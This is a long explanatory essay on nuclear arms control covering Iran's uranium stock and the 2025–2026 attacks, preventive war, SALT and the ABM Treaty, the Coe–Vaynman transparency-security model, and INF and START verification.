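- For 15 years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of it in the form of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges spin), and do no enrichment at Fordow.
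- For ten years it would enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of an old design.
- It would rebuild a reactor at Arak so that the reactor produced little plutonium.

Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to let inspectors monitor its centrifuge production for 20 years and its uranium mills for 25. To cheat, it would have needed secret supplies of both uranium and centrifuges. American officials estimated that the limits lengthened the time Iran needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

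Critics objected that the main limits would expire, that Iran kept its enrichment technology and that the deal did not cover its missiles. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then exceeded them step by step. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to its centrifuge workshops. That April an explosion damaged Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and within days began enriching to 60 per cent. Iran expanded its programme in response to both the sanctions and the sabotage, which were meant to hold it back.

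### The stock of June 2025 in "significant quantities"

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to about 60 per cent when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, and the agency estimated the rest from Iran's production records. No other non-nuclear member of the treaty has accumulated such material.

The IAEA expresses the importance of a stock in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA sets it at 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so the calculation has two steps:

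440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235

264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.6 significant quantities

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that Iran could make as many as ten bombs if it decided to, but that this did not mean it had any (Associated Press, 2025).

By comparison, the 2015 deal allowed Iran about 203 kilograms of uranium, not counting the fluorine in the gas. Enriched to 3.67 per cent, this contained 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, about a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA sets that quantity at 75 kilograms of uranium-235 because low-enriched uranium is harder to use for a bomb.

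The figure of 10.6 measures material, not finished weapons. An experienced designer could manage with less than 25 kilograms per bomb, and a beginner might need more. Iran would probably have enriched the gas further, to about 90 per cent, and would then have had to turn it into metal and build a working device around it. Its plants could have done the further enrichment in weeks, because Iran had already done well over nine-tenths of the work by reaching 60 per cent. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of unwanted uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 60 per cent enrichment there are two for every three, and at 90 per cent one for every nine.

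### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The same day Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning and the visit never took place. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel argued that it could not wait, because Iran was too close to being able to build one.

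Israel attacked Iran for 12 days. On 22 June American bombers struck Fordow and Natanz with the heaviest bunker-piercing bombs in existence, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Trump said the programme had been "obliterated". The campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to inspectors, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The IAEA lists seven damaged facilities that had contained nuclear material. But nobody showed that the bombs had destroyed the enriched uranium, much of which Iran kept in tunnels at Isfahan.

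The war also ended most of the inspections. Before June 2025 the IAEA carried out near-daily inspections in Iran, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran suspended cooperation in July. It agreed in September to a procedure for inspectors to return, then cancelled the agreement in November after the IAEA's board passed another resolution. Inspectors visited some undamaged sites but none that Israel or the United States had bombed.

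On 28 February 2026, two days after a round of talks in Geneva that Grossi attended, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. They killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran responded by firing missiles across the region and closing the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. Nuclear sites were a smaller part of this campaign. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, a heavy water plant, and a structure about 350 metres from the power reactor at Bushehr. In November 2026, The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* did not describe any attack on nuclear sites since June 2025 as major.

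Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the highly enriched uranium remained at Isfahan. Earlier that year, his agency had seen vehicles moving regularly around the tunnel entrance but could not find out why. In a report of 13 November, it said it could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Both figures are estimates of what Iran had before the first attack. The agency doesn't know exactly where the fourth enrichment plant is, or whether it contains nuclear material. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American group that analyses nuclear programmes, had already described a near-total loss of monitoring in June.

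Since February 2026 inspectors have visited only Bushehr, which is not an enrichment site. Iran says safe access to the bombed plants is impossible. The United States, Britain, France and Germany, citing Grossi, reply that no technical obstacle remains. In November Iran, Russia and China said the full return of inspectors would require an end to the fighting and the threats, and credible guarantees against another attack, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

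Iran has a bargaining motive for keeping its uranium stock hidden, but it also has some reason to fear inspections, because an inspector's report on where the uranium is could help an attacker choose targets. The United States made this problem worse in November by offering $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work. Iran said the offer might tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi promised to protect confidential information.

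The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against and can veto any action there, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes a response as unlikely. Both countries let the council impose sanctions after an earlier referral in 2006.

Negotiations have not resolved what happens to the uranium. In November, Iran ruled out sending it abroad, as International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026) reported. On 4 December, with an American blockade of Iranian ports in force and the strait still dangerous for shipping, Trump said he no longer needed a deal and that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

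The attacks have probably set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, and no public evidence shows that it has built a bomb. But the attacks have made any secret effort harder to detect, and may have persuaded Iran's new leaders that they need a weapon. If Iran can still reach its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a small hidden plant could enrich it to weapons grade. Iran could still give up the stock in a settlement or turn it into weapons, and how the attacks are judged will depend largely on which it does.

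### The conditions for success

The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* considers the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria and the wartime attacks on a heavy water plant in Norway that supplied Germany's nuclear research. It concludes that limited attacks may halt a programme for a time, but that they may also lead a state with advanced nuclear skills to try harder and hide its work, and leave the attacker feeling safer than it is.

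Force has worked best early, when a programme depended on one or two visible plants that the state could not easily replace, and when the state could not retaliate strongly. Syria met all these conditions. Iraq in 1981 met most of them, but it had its own scientists and a leader willing to fund a second attempt. Iran met none, since it had thousands of trained people, made its own centrifuges and could disrupt the world's oil supply. A state's ability to retaliate affects how much harm an attacker suffers more than whether it attacks, as Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding would suggest.

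Iraq after 1991 shows another way for force to succeed. The defeated government had to admit inspectors, who found and dismantled what the bombing had missed. This took a ground war and years of sanctions, and it did not prevent the invasion of 2003. Preventive war depends on judging a rival's future intentions and hidden capabilities, and by 2003 the American government was badly wrong about both.

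### China in 1963–64 and the established nuclear powers

American officials considered preventive action against China before its first nuclear test. President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be extremely dangerous. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator at the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help to stop China or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials then studied air strikes and raids by commandos from Taiwan.

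In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against attacking China's nuclear facilities. He expected that a few Chinese bombs would change little in Asia, since China would not dare to use them against a far stronger United States. He also warned that bombing might miss plants that American intelligence had not found, and that China could rebuild within several years. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. They left open the possibility of striking if war broke out for other reasons, and of approaching the Soviet Union again about joint action.

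China tested its bomb a month later. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so a strike based on their expectations might well have missed the enrichment plant. China then kept a fairly small arsenal for decades. The planner's forecast proved more accurate than the president's fears, though nobody could have been sure of that in 1964.

The Soviet Union also considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, during border fighting with China, and its officials asked foreign governments how they would react. Historians disagree about whether this was a serious plan or a bluff. By then China had been testing nuclear weapons for five years, and the United States signalled that it opposed an attack.

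To disarm a state that already has the bomb, an attacker must destroy nearly every weapon at once. Suppose a state has 60 warheads, about as many as North Korea, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one survives is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying a single reactor would, with the same accuracy, have only a 5 per cent chance of destroying the whole arsenal. The odds would be better if the warheads were stored together and worse if they were on submarines or mobile launchers. A surviving warhead could destroy a city, but an attacker who misses a centrifuge plant has time to attack again. Some American officers argued for attacking the Soviet Union while its arsenal was still small, but Truman and Eisenhower both rejected the idea.

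States can therefore use force against horizontal proliferation but not against the arsenals of established nuclear powers. This limit also matters for proposals to threaten AI facilities. No state has tried to disarm an established nuclear power by force, although nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack on their owners. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed several nuclear-capable Russian bombers, but Ukraine's aim was to stop Russia from using them to fire conventional missiles.

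## SALT and the ABM Treaty: limits that let arsenals grow

Neither superpower could safely disarm the other by force, so any limit on their arsenals had to come from an agreement. In January 1964 the United States proposed a verified freeze on both sides' long-range nuclear forces. The Soviet Union, which was far behind, refused. By November 1969, when the two countries opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Helsinki, the Soviet Union had almost caught up in missile numbers. Both countries were developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors that destroy incoming warheads.

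Each side feared the other's interceptors because they could weaken its ability to retaliate. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and expects 200 to survive a surprise attack. If the attacker can shoot down 150 of those, only 50 get through, and the attacker might risk striking first. The same interceptors would make little difference against all 1,000 warheads. Missile defence is therefore most useful to the side that strikes first, and the obvious response is to build more warheads.

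The Soviet Union had begun deploying interceptors around Moscow by 1966. The United States was developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets and so overwhelm a small defence. President Johnson wanted to avoid the cost of a race in interceptors but feared that conservatives would punish him if he limited the American programme alone, so he proposed talks. Soviet leaders at first saw no reason to limit a weapon that protected their people, and by the time they agreed to talks, Johnson was about to leave office.

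Officials in the Nixon administration wanted different things from SALT. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018), the State Department and the arms control agency hoped to ban interceptors because they thought them destabilising. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to build twelve interceptor sites because he believed American electronics would produce a much better system than the Soviet one. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, wanted an agreement that "preserves 'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

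Congress settled the argument. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase of the system, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird concluded that Congress would not fund twelve sites, so he began to favour a treaty limiting the Soviet Union to the few sites Congress would fund. In April 1970 the United States proposed very low limits, and Soviet negotiators accepted the idea at once. Laird's department later asked, without success, for four American sites to one Soviet site.

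### The agreements of May 1972

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty, which had no expiry date, allowed each country to defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each. The two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not grow into a national defence. The treaty also banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, and required new early-warning radars to be on a country's borders and face outwards. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept one in North Dakota, which it closed in 1976 after a few months of full operation.

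The second document, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. A launcher is a silo on land or a launch tube in a submarine. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives these limits:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
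| Most submarine launch tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

A country could add submarine tubes only by dismantling the same number of older launchers. The United States accepted lower numbers partly because the agreement left out bombers, where it had a large lead, and partly because it was years ahead with MIRVs. Many senators disliked the unequal limits, and Congress asked that any future treaty set equal ones.

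The agreement forbade converting silos to hold heavy missiles, but the negotiators never agreed on what counted as "heavy". The American delegation regretted this and announced its own definition in the statements attached to the text in FAS's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972). The Soviet Union soon replaced many of its lighter missiles with a much larger model, the SS-19. American critics called this cheating, but the Soviet Union had never accepted the American definition.

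### How the warheads multiplied

The Interim Agreement did not limit warheads, and Article IV expressly let both sides modernise and replace their missiles. By 1975 the United States had put Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, in 550 silos that had held single-warhead missiles:

Before: 550 silos × 1 warhead = 550 warheads

After: 550 silos × 3 warheads = 1,650 warheads

The number of warheads in those silos tripled, but the number of silos stayed the same, so the United States had broken no rule. The total across all 1,054 American silos rose from 1,054 warheads to 2,154. The growth at sea was larger. The United States fitted 31 submarines with 496 Poseidon missiles, which typically carried about ten warheads each, or nearly 5,000 in all. The Soviet Union first tested MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them soon afterwards.

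| | American strategic warheads | Soviet strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| 1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| 1977 | 8,500 | 4,000 |
| 1980 | 9,200 | 6,000 |

*Rounded American estimates of the weapons on long-range missiles and bombers. Other counts differ, mainly because analysts make different assumptions about how many bombs each aircraft would carry.*

Each country therefore added about 3,500 strategic warheads in the eight years after it signed the Interim Agreement.

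MIRVs also made silos more vulnerable. Aiming two warheads at each of the 1,054 American silos would have taken 2,108 warheads, more than the Soviet Union could have launched from its 1,618 silos with one warhead per missile. By the early 1980s, however, it had 308 very large SS-18 missiles that could carry ten warheads each, or 3,080 in total. That was enough to aim two at each American silo and have nearly 1,000 left. American submarines would still have survived to retaliate, but the threat to the silos became a standard argument for building new American missiles. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world with MIRVs.

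### Why rivals refuse inspections

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers a general explanation for such narrow agreements. Like the rivals in Verdier's model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, two states that both arm would be better off if neither did. The usual explanation for the lack of deals is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state could remove this fear by letting its rival inspect whatever it liked, and their theory addresses why states refuse to do so.

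In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Leaving aside the lower value of future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The right-hand side is what the state can expect to gain by cheating. A secret attempt to arm costs *k* and has a probability *λ* of succeeding in a given period, and success is worth *G* more than being caught and punished. The left-hand side is what the state can expect to lose. *S* is the most its rival can offer for compliance, which comes from the money the deal saves and the danger it avoids. The state loses this reward if it succeeds, because its new weapons then become obvious, or if it fails and its rival detects the attempt, which happens with probability *τ*.

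Suppose *S* is 10, *k* is 1, *λ* is 0.1 and *G* is 60. The expected gain from cheating is 5, and the expected loss is 1 + 9*τ*. The deal therefore holds only if monitoring would catch at least 44 per cent of unfinished attempts (*τ* ≥ 0.44). Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It rises when cheating would work faster or change the balance of power more. A limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban because a few hidden weapons matter less when both sides may keep a hundred.

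If satellites and spies can meet the requirement, the two states can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise, the state that might arm has to admit inspectors. But what they learn can also help an attacker, as Iran has reason to fear. Beyond some level of access, the monitoring state would gain more by using what it has learned to attack than by keeping the deal. That level is the security requirement, a ceiling on *τ*. If the ceiling in the example is 0.6, both sides can accept inspections that catch between 44 and 60 per cent of attempts. If it is 0.3, no deal is possible, because any inspections good enough to deter cheating would expose too much.

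This is the transparency-security trade-off. Without it, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting cheating may be, because inspectors could see everything.

### Battleships, palaces and silos

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could track it. A factory could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, and a country with conscription could expand its army fast, so limits on either would have needed inspectors. The Allies had inspected Germany after 1919, and both Britain and France thought this had worked, but Britain would not accept inspections itself. Its naval leaders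 feared that inspections would reveal what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

After the Gulf War, the American government could not tell from outside Iraq whether Saddam Hussein had ended his weapons programmes. Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons work until Saddam's son-in-law defected. Inspectors wanted to search Saddam's palaces and question his Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons. But he lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him from assassination. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. Saddam therefore obstructed searches even after he had suspended the programmes, and senior American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

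The Iraqi case strongly supports the claim that fear of exposure can make an innocent government look guilty. Coe and Vaynman go further, saying that without the trade-off the United States would have been satisfied and the war avoided. This is doubtful, because inspectors returned in November 2002 with much wider access, including to palaces, and the United States invaded four months later without waiting for them to finish.

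The superpowers recognised the trade-off early. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. A 1959 Soviet disarmament proposal described the same problem. In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman compare the freeze that failed in 1964 with SALT. The freeze would have needed inspectors on both sides' territory, which American officials privately disliked almost as much as Soviet officials did. Coe and Vaynman argue that SALT succeeded because satellites had become good enough to replace the inspectors.

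Satellites explain only part of the change. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, though their pictures improved greatly during the decade, which made an agreement possible to check. The Soviet Union also gained a reason to want one. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States. By 1972 the two sides were nearly equal, and a freeze on launchers favoured the Soviet Union.

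### What satellites could count

Satellites can easily count missile silos, because building one takes many months of digging, pouring concrete and laying roads and cables, and the finished silo can't be moved. Missile submarines are also hard to hide while they are being built or repaired. In both agreements, the two countries promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, no earlier treaty had prohibited such interference.

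SALT limited launchers because satellites could not count warheads and could not count missiles reliably. A Minuteman III with one warhead looks the same from orbit as one with three, because the warheads sit under a cover at the tip of the missile, beneath a closed silo lid. To count them, an inspector would have to stand beside the missile while soldiers removed the cover, and might learn how the warheads were built. American officials had worried about this in 1964. Missiles were hard to count because a country can keep spares in a warehouse.

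The difficulty of inspection only partly explains why SALT failed to stop MIRVs. A missile has to release its warheads in test flights before anyone can rely on it, and radars and listening posts could observe those flights from a distance. The United States had nearly finished its MIRV tests and was unwilling to give up its lead. In 1970 it offered to ban tests and deployment, but demanded on-site inspections that it expected the Soviet Union to refuse. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not tests, which it still needed to carry out.

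SALT II, which Brezhnev and President Carter signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, used test flights to get around the counting problem. If a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as a MIRV missile, however many warheads it carried. The treaty limited each side to a total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250. No more than 820 of the launchers could hold land-based missiles with MIRVs, and no land-based missile could have more than ten warheads. These limits were high enough to let both arsenals keep growing. Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and the treaty never entered into force. Both countries largely kept to its limits until 1986, when the United States deliberately exceeded one of them.

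### Did SALT restrain the arms race?

There is a strong case that SALT merely ratified existing plans on the American side. The United States had stopped adding silos in 1967 and had no plans for more. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a briefing making the American case for the agreements, concedes that apart from fitting MIRVs to Poseidon, the country had no active submarine-missile programme when the talks began. Its next submarine would not be ready until the late 1970s at the earliest, after the freeze was due to expire. SALT did not limit the programmes the United States did want to pursue, above all MIRVs.

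The freeze may have restrained the Soviet Union more. The same briefing estimates that the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 within five years. If so, the ceiling of 62 prevented about 20. The Soviet Union might not have intended to exceed its existing number of land-based missiles, according to the briefing, and the same may have been true of submarines. But it dismantled more than 200 older silos and launch pads as it added submarine tubes, and later removed the tubes from some of its older submarines to stay within the limit. Without the agreement, it would have had less reason to scrap these launchers so soon.

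There is a stronger case that the ABM Treaty slowed the race. With at most 100 interceptors, neither country could stop an attack by thousands of warheads, so neither had to build more warheads just to get past the other's defences. If the United States had built Laird's twelve sites and the Soviet Union had matched them, both would have had that reason to build more. Yet the United States had justified MIRVs largely as an answer to Soviet defences, and it kept deploying them after the treaty had limited those defences to a token force. Its military also wanted more warheads to aim at Soviet silos, and some officials wanted insurance in case the Soviet Union left the treaty. The treaty removed one motive for building warheads, but the others were enough to keep both arsenals growing.

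The SALT talks also produced methods that later negotiators used. During SALT II, the Soviet Union gave the United States official figures for its own forces, which it had always refused to do before. START, the treaty that cut both arsenals in the 1990s, kept SALT II's definition of an intercontinental missile as one with a range above 5,500 kilometres. It also counted warheads by missile type in a similar way, but added the on-site inspections that SALT had avoided.

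The 1972 agreements also created a Standing Consultative Commission, where each side could privately question the other's conduct. In its history of the ABM Treaty, FAS reports that whenever the United States raised a concern there, the Soviet Union either stopped the activity or provided information that settled the matter. That changed in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside its territory, where the treaty forbade such radars. It denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and dismantled the radar.

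American supporters of missile defence had always regarded the ABM Treaty as temporary. Maurer explains that they had insisted on a clause allowing withdrawal on six months' notice and kept the right to do research while they waited for better technology and a friendlier Congress. By the late 1990s they thought the technology was ready, and North Korea and other small missile powers gave them a new reason to use it. Russia refused to amend the treaty to allow the defences the Clinton administration wanted. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and it took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, which had not entered into force and would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles.

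## The INF Treaty and START: when arsenals did shrink

SALT capped launchers but let the number of warheads grow. The next two treaties made both superpowers destroy missiles while the other side's inspectors watched. These treaties are the best reason to doubt that arms control between established nuclear powers failed. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missile. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, START I, cut the long-range forces that SALT had only limited.

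### From deadlock to a ban

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any country in Western Europe. The United States had no comparable missile on land. In December 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Europe, the Pershing II and a ground-launched cruise missile, while offering to negotiate.

In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of this type. According to Perkovich's *No Losers*, Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, had persuaded Reagan to ask for zero partly because hawkish administrations sometimes have to appear to pursue arms control before Congress will pay for new weapons. The Soviet Union instead proposed a ceiling of 300 and wanted British and French forces taken into account. It broke off the talks when the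 first American missiles arrived in late 1983. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) reports that most analysts thought Moscow had been counting on public protest in the host countries to stop the deployment.

Talks resumed in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. He at first refused to make a deal on intermediate-range missiles without limits on strategic weapons and on Reagan's planned missile defences. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) includes records of the February 1987 meeting at which the Politburo dropped this condition. By that summer both sides had accepted a worldwide ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Gorbachev also gave up the new Oka missile, although Soviet officials put its range at only 400 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy 239 of them,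 and many in its military resented the concession.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692. Each country could remove and keep the warheads before destroying the missiles, so the treaty did not require either to dismantle any warheads.

### Why zero was easier to check than 300

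The SS-20 travelled on a large truck and could be hidden in a forest or a shed, so analysts could not count it from satellite images as they counted silos. A photograph of one SS-20 on a road would be enough to prove a violation of a ban, but under a ceiling of 300 it would have proved nothing unless American analysts also knew where all the others were.

Suppose a country hides 20 missiles, and its rival has a 10 per cent chance of spotting each one in a given year. If the chances are independent, the probability of spotting at least one is

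1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Under a ban, that sighting would prove a violation, whereas under a ceiling the hidden missile would look like a legal one. A ban also ends test flights, crew training and production. A country with a permitted force continues all three and could use them to support a hidden force.

The INF Treaty's success is weak evidence that countries could verify a ban on all nuclear weapons. A few hidden SS-20s would have given little advantage, because both countries kept thousands of long-range warheads, which Bohlen and colleagues call "strategic insurance". Countries would have no such insurance under a total ban, so the treaty's success seems compatible with Coe and Vaynman's point that a total ban needs closer monitoring than a limit of 100 weapons.

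### Inspectors at the factory gate

In March 1987 the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, and Soviet negotiators unexpectedly accepted. American officials then had second thoughts about letting Soviet inspectors into any factory they chose, and the final treaty confined inspections to listed sites. It was still the first treaty to put American inspectors on Soviet soil, as the Carnegie Endowment notes. Inspectors checked each side's declared numbers, watched the destruction, confirmed that bases had closed and made short-notice visits. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American inspection agency carried out 452 of these inspections and escorted 270 foreign teams.

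The hardest problem was telling apart two missiles made at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow. A factory there had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a legal long-range missile with a very similar first stage. Both left the plant by rail in canisters of similar size and weight. One difference inspectors could measure was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25.

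The solution was portal monitoring, or watching a factory's exits without going inside. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, up to 30 Americans could live beside the plant for as long as 13 years and watch its gates day and night. They weighed and measured any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile, and could scan its contents with an imaging device. Eight times a year they could choose a canister and have it opened. The Soviets could not predict which one, so hiding an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister was always risky. Soviet inspectors did similar work outside a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

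The arrangement nearly broke down in March 1990, when Soviet officials objected to the X-ray system and let three missile railcars leave without a scan. The American inspectors insisted on opening one canister, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on new operating procedures, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts. The scans resumed by the end of the month. The suspected violation led to technical talks because both governments wanted the treaty to work.

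### START I: counting what remained

START I could not rely on a ban, since both countries intended to keep most types of long-range weapon. President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed it in July 1991, and it set the same limits for each side:

- 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 6,000 warheads attributed to them, with no more than 4,900 on missiles
- 154 heavy missiles, half the number of SS-18s the Soviet Union had

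Under the treaty's rules each country had more than 10,000 warheads in 1990, so the limit required a cut of about 40 per cent.

As in SALT II, the negotiators assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, so every deployed SS-18 counted as ten. They treated bombers more leniently because bombers take hours to reach their targets and are poorly suited to a surprise attack. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could hold. Both countries could therefore keep well over 6,000 real weapons.

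Every six months each country gave the other a full list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations, and reported changes in between. It also had to broadcast the data from its missile tests without encryption and hand over the recordings, which showed how many warheads a missile could release.

Inspectors could also count warheads directly, which SALT had never allowed. Up to ten times a year, they could go to a base, pick a missile and have its nose cone removed. Soldiers could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count their outlines without seeing their design. This eased the conflict between transparency and security, since inspectors learned the one number the treaty depended on and little else. Monitoring on this scale needed a large staff. The American inspection agency grew to 760 people between 1991 and 1994, according to Harahan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear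 Forces Treaty*.

Even the Americans, who had long demanded more inspections, did not always welcome them. During START negotiations in December 1987, Soviet Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev offered to let inspectors count the bombs on each bomber. Paul Nitze, the American negotiator, replied, "We cannot agree to that."

START I took effect only in December 1994. The Soviet Union had broken up five months after signing it, and Russia would not proceed until Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and Russia finished their cuts in December 2001.

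### The withdrawals of 1991

The fastest reductions were made without a treaty. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union began to break up. Thousands of its short-range nuclear weapons were in republics that might soon be independent. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and would remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He asked Gorbachev to do the same, and on 5 October Gorbachev announced similar measures.

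Neither government signed anything or admitted inspectors. A treaty on such small, portable weapons might have taken years to negotiate, and Bush was worried about the coming months. By mid-1992 the Russians had brought the short-range weapons back from the other republics, and the Americans had withdrawn theirs from South Korea and from ships at sea.

American officials later accused Russia of failing to destroy all the warheads it had promised to, and Russia denied it. Neither government could prove its case, because there had been no verification and the two had never exchanged figures.

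### How much did the treaties cause?

Britain and France also cut their arsenals, although no treaty limited them.

| | Largest stockpile | Usable warheads, start of 2026 | Fall | Treaty limits on warheads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 31,300 (1967) | 3,700 | 88% | Yes, until 2026 |
| Soviet Union / Russia | about 40,000 (1986) | 4,400 | 89% | Yes, until 2026 |
| Britain | about 500 (1970s) | 225 | 55% | No |
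| France | about 540 (early 1990s) | 290 | 46% | No |

*All but the American peak are estimates. The treaties limited warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, not whole stockpiles.*

The United States has published its past stockpile figures, so its cuts can be compared with the treaties. The stockpile had already fallen by about a quarter before the INF Treaty, as the armed forces retired old short-range and air-defence weapons. The steepest drop came in the year after Bush's announcement, from about 19,000 warheads in September 1991 to 13,700 a year later, before START I was in force. While the two countries carried out START I, from 1994 to 2001, the American stockpile fell only from about 11,000 to 10,500. The treaty let each side store the warheads it took off its missiles. President George W. Bush's administration then cut the total from about 10,000 in 2003 to 5,700 in 2007. A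 short treaty with Russia limited deployed warheads in those years, but Bush himself decided to reduce the whole stockpile.

Russia's reductions owed more to poverty. Its economy shrank by roughly two-fifths in the 1990s, and it could not afford to replace ageing missiles, some of which came from factories in Ukraine. The United States paid for part of the dismantling. By December 2001 Russia had 1,136 long-range missiles and bombers as counted under START I, far fewer than the 1,600 the treaty allowed.

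The United States had 5,949 warheads under the same counting rules, just below the limit of 6,000. The treaty probably held that number down at first. But by the late 1990s Congress had barred the president from going below START I levels until the next treaty took effect, so those levels had also become a minimum.

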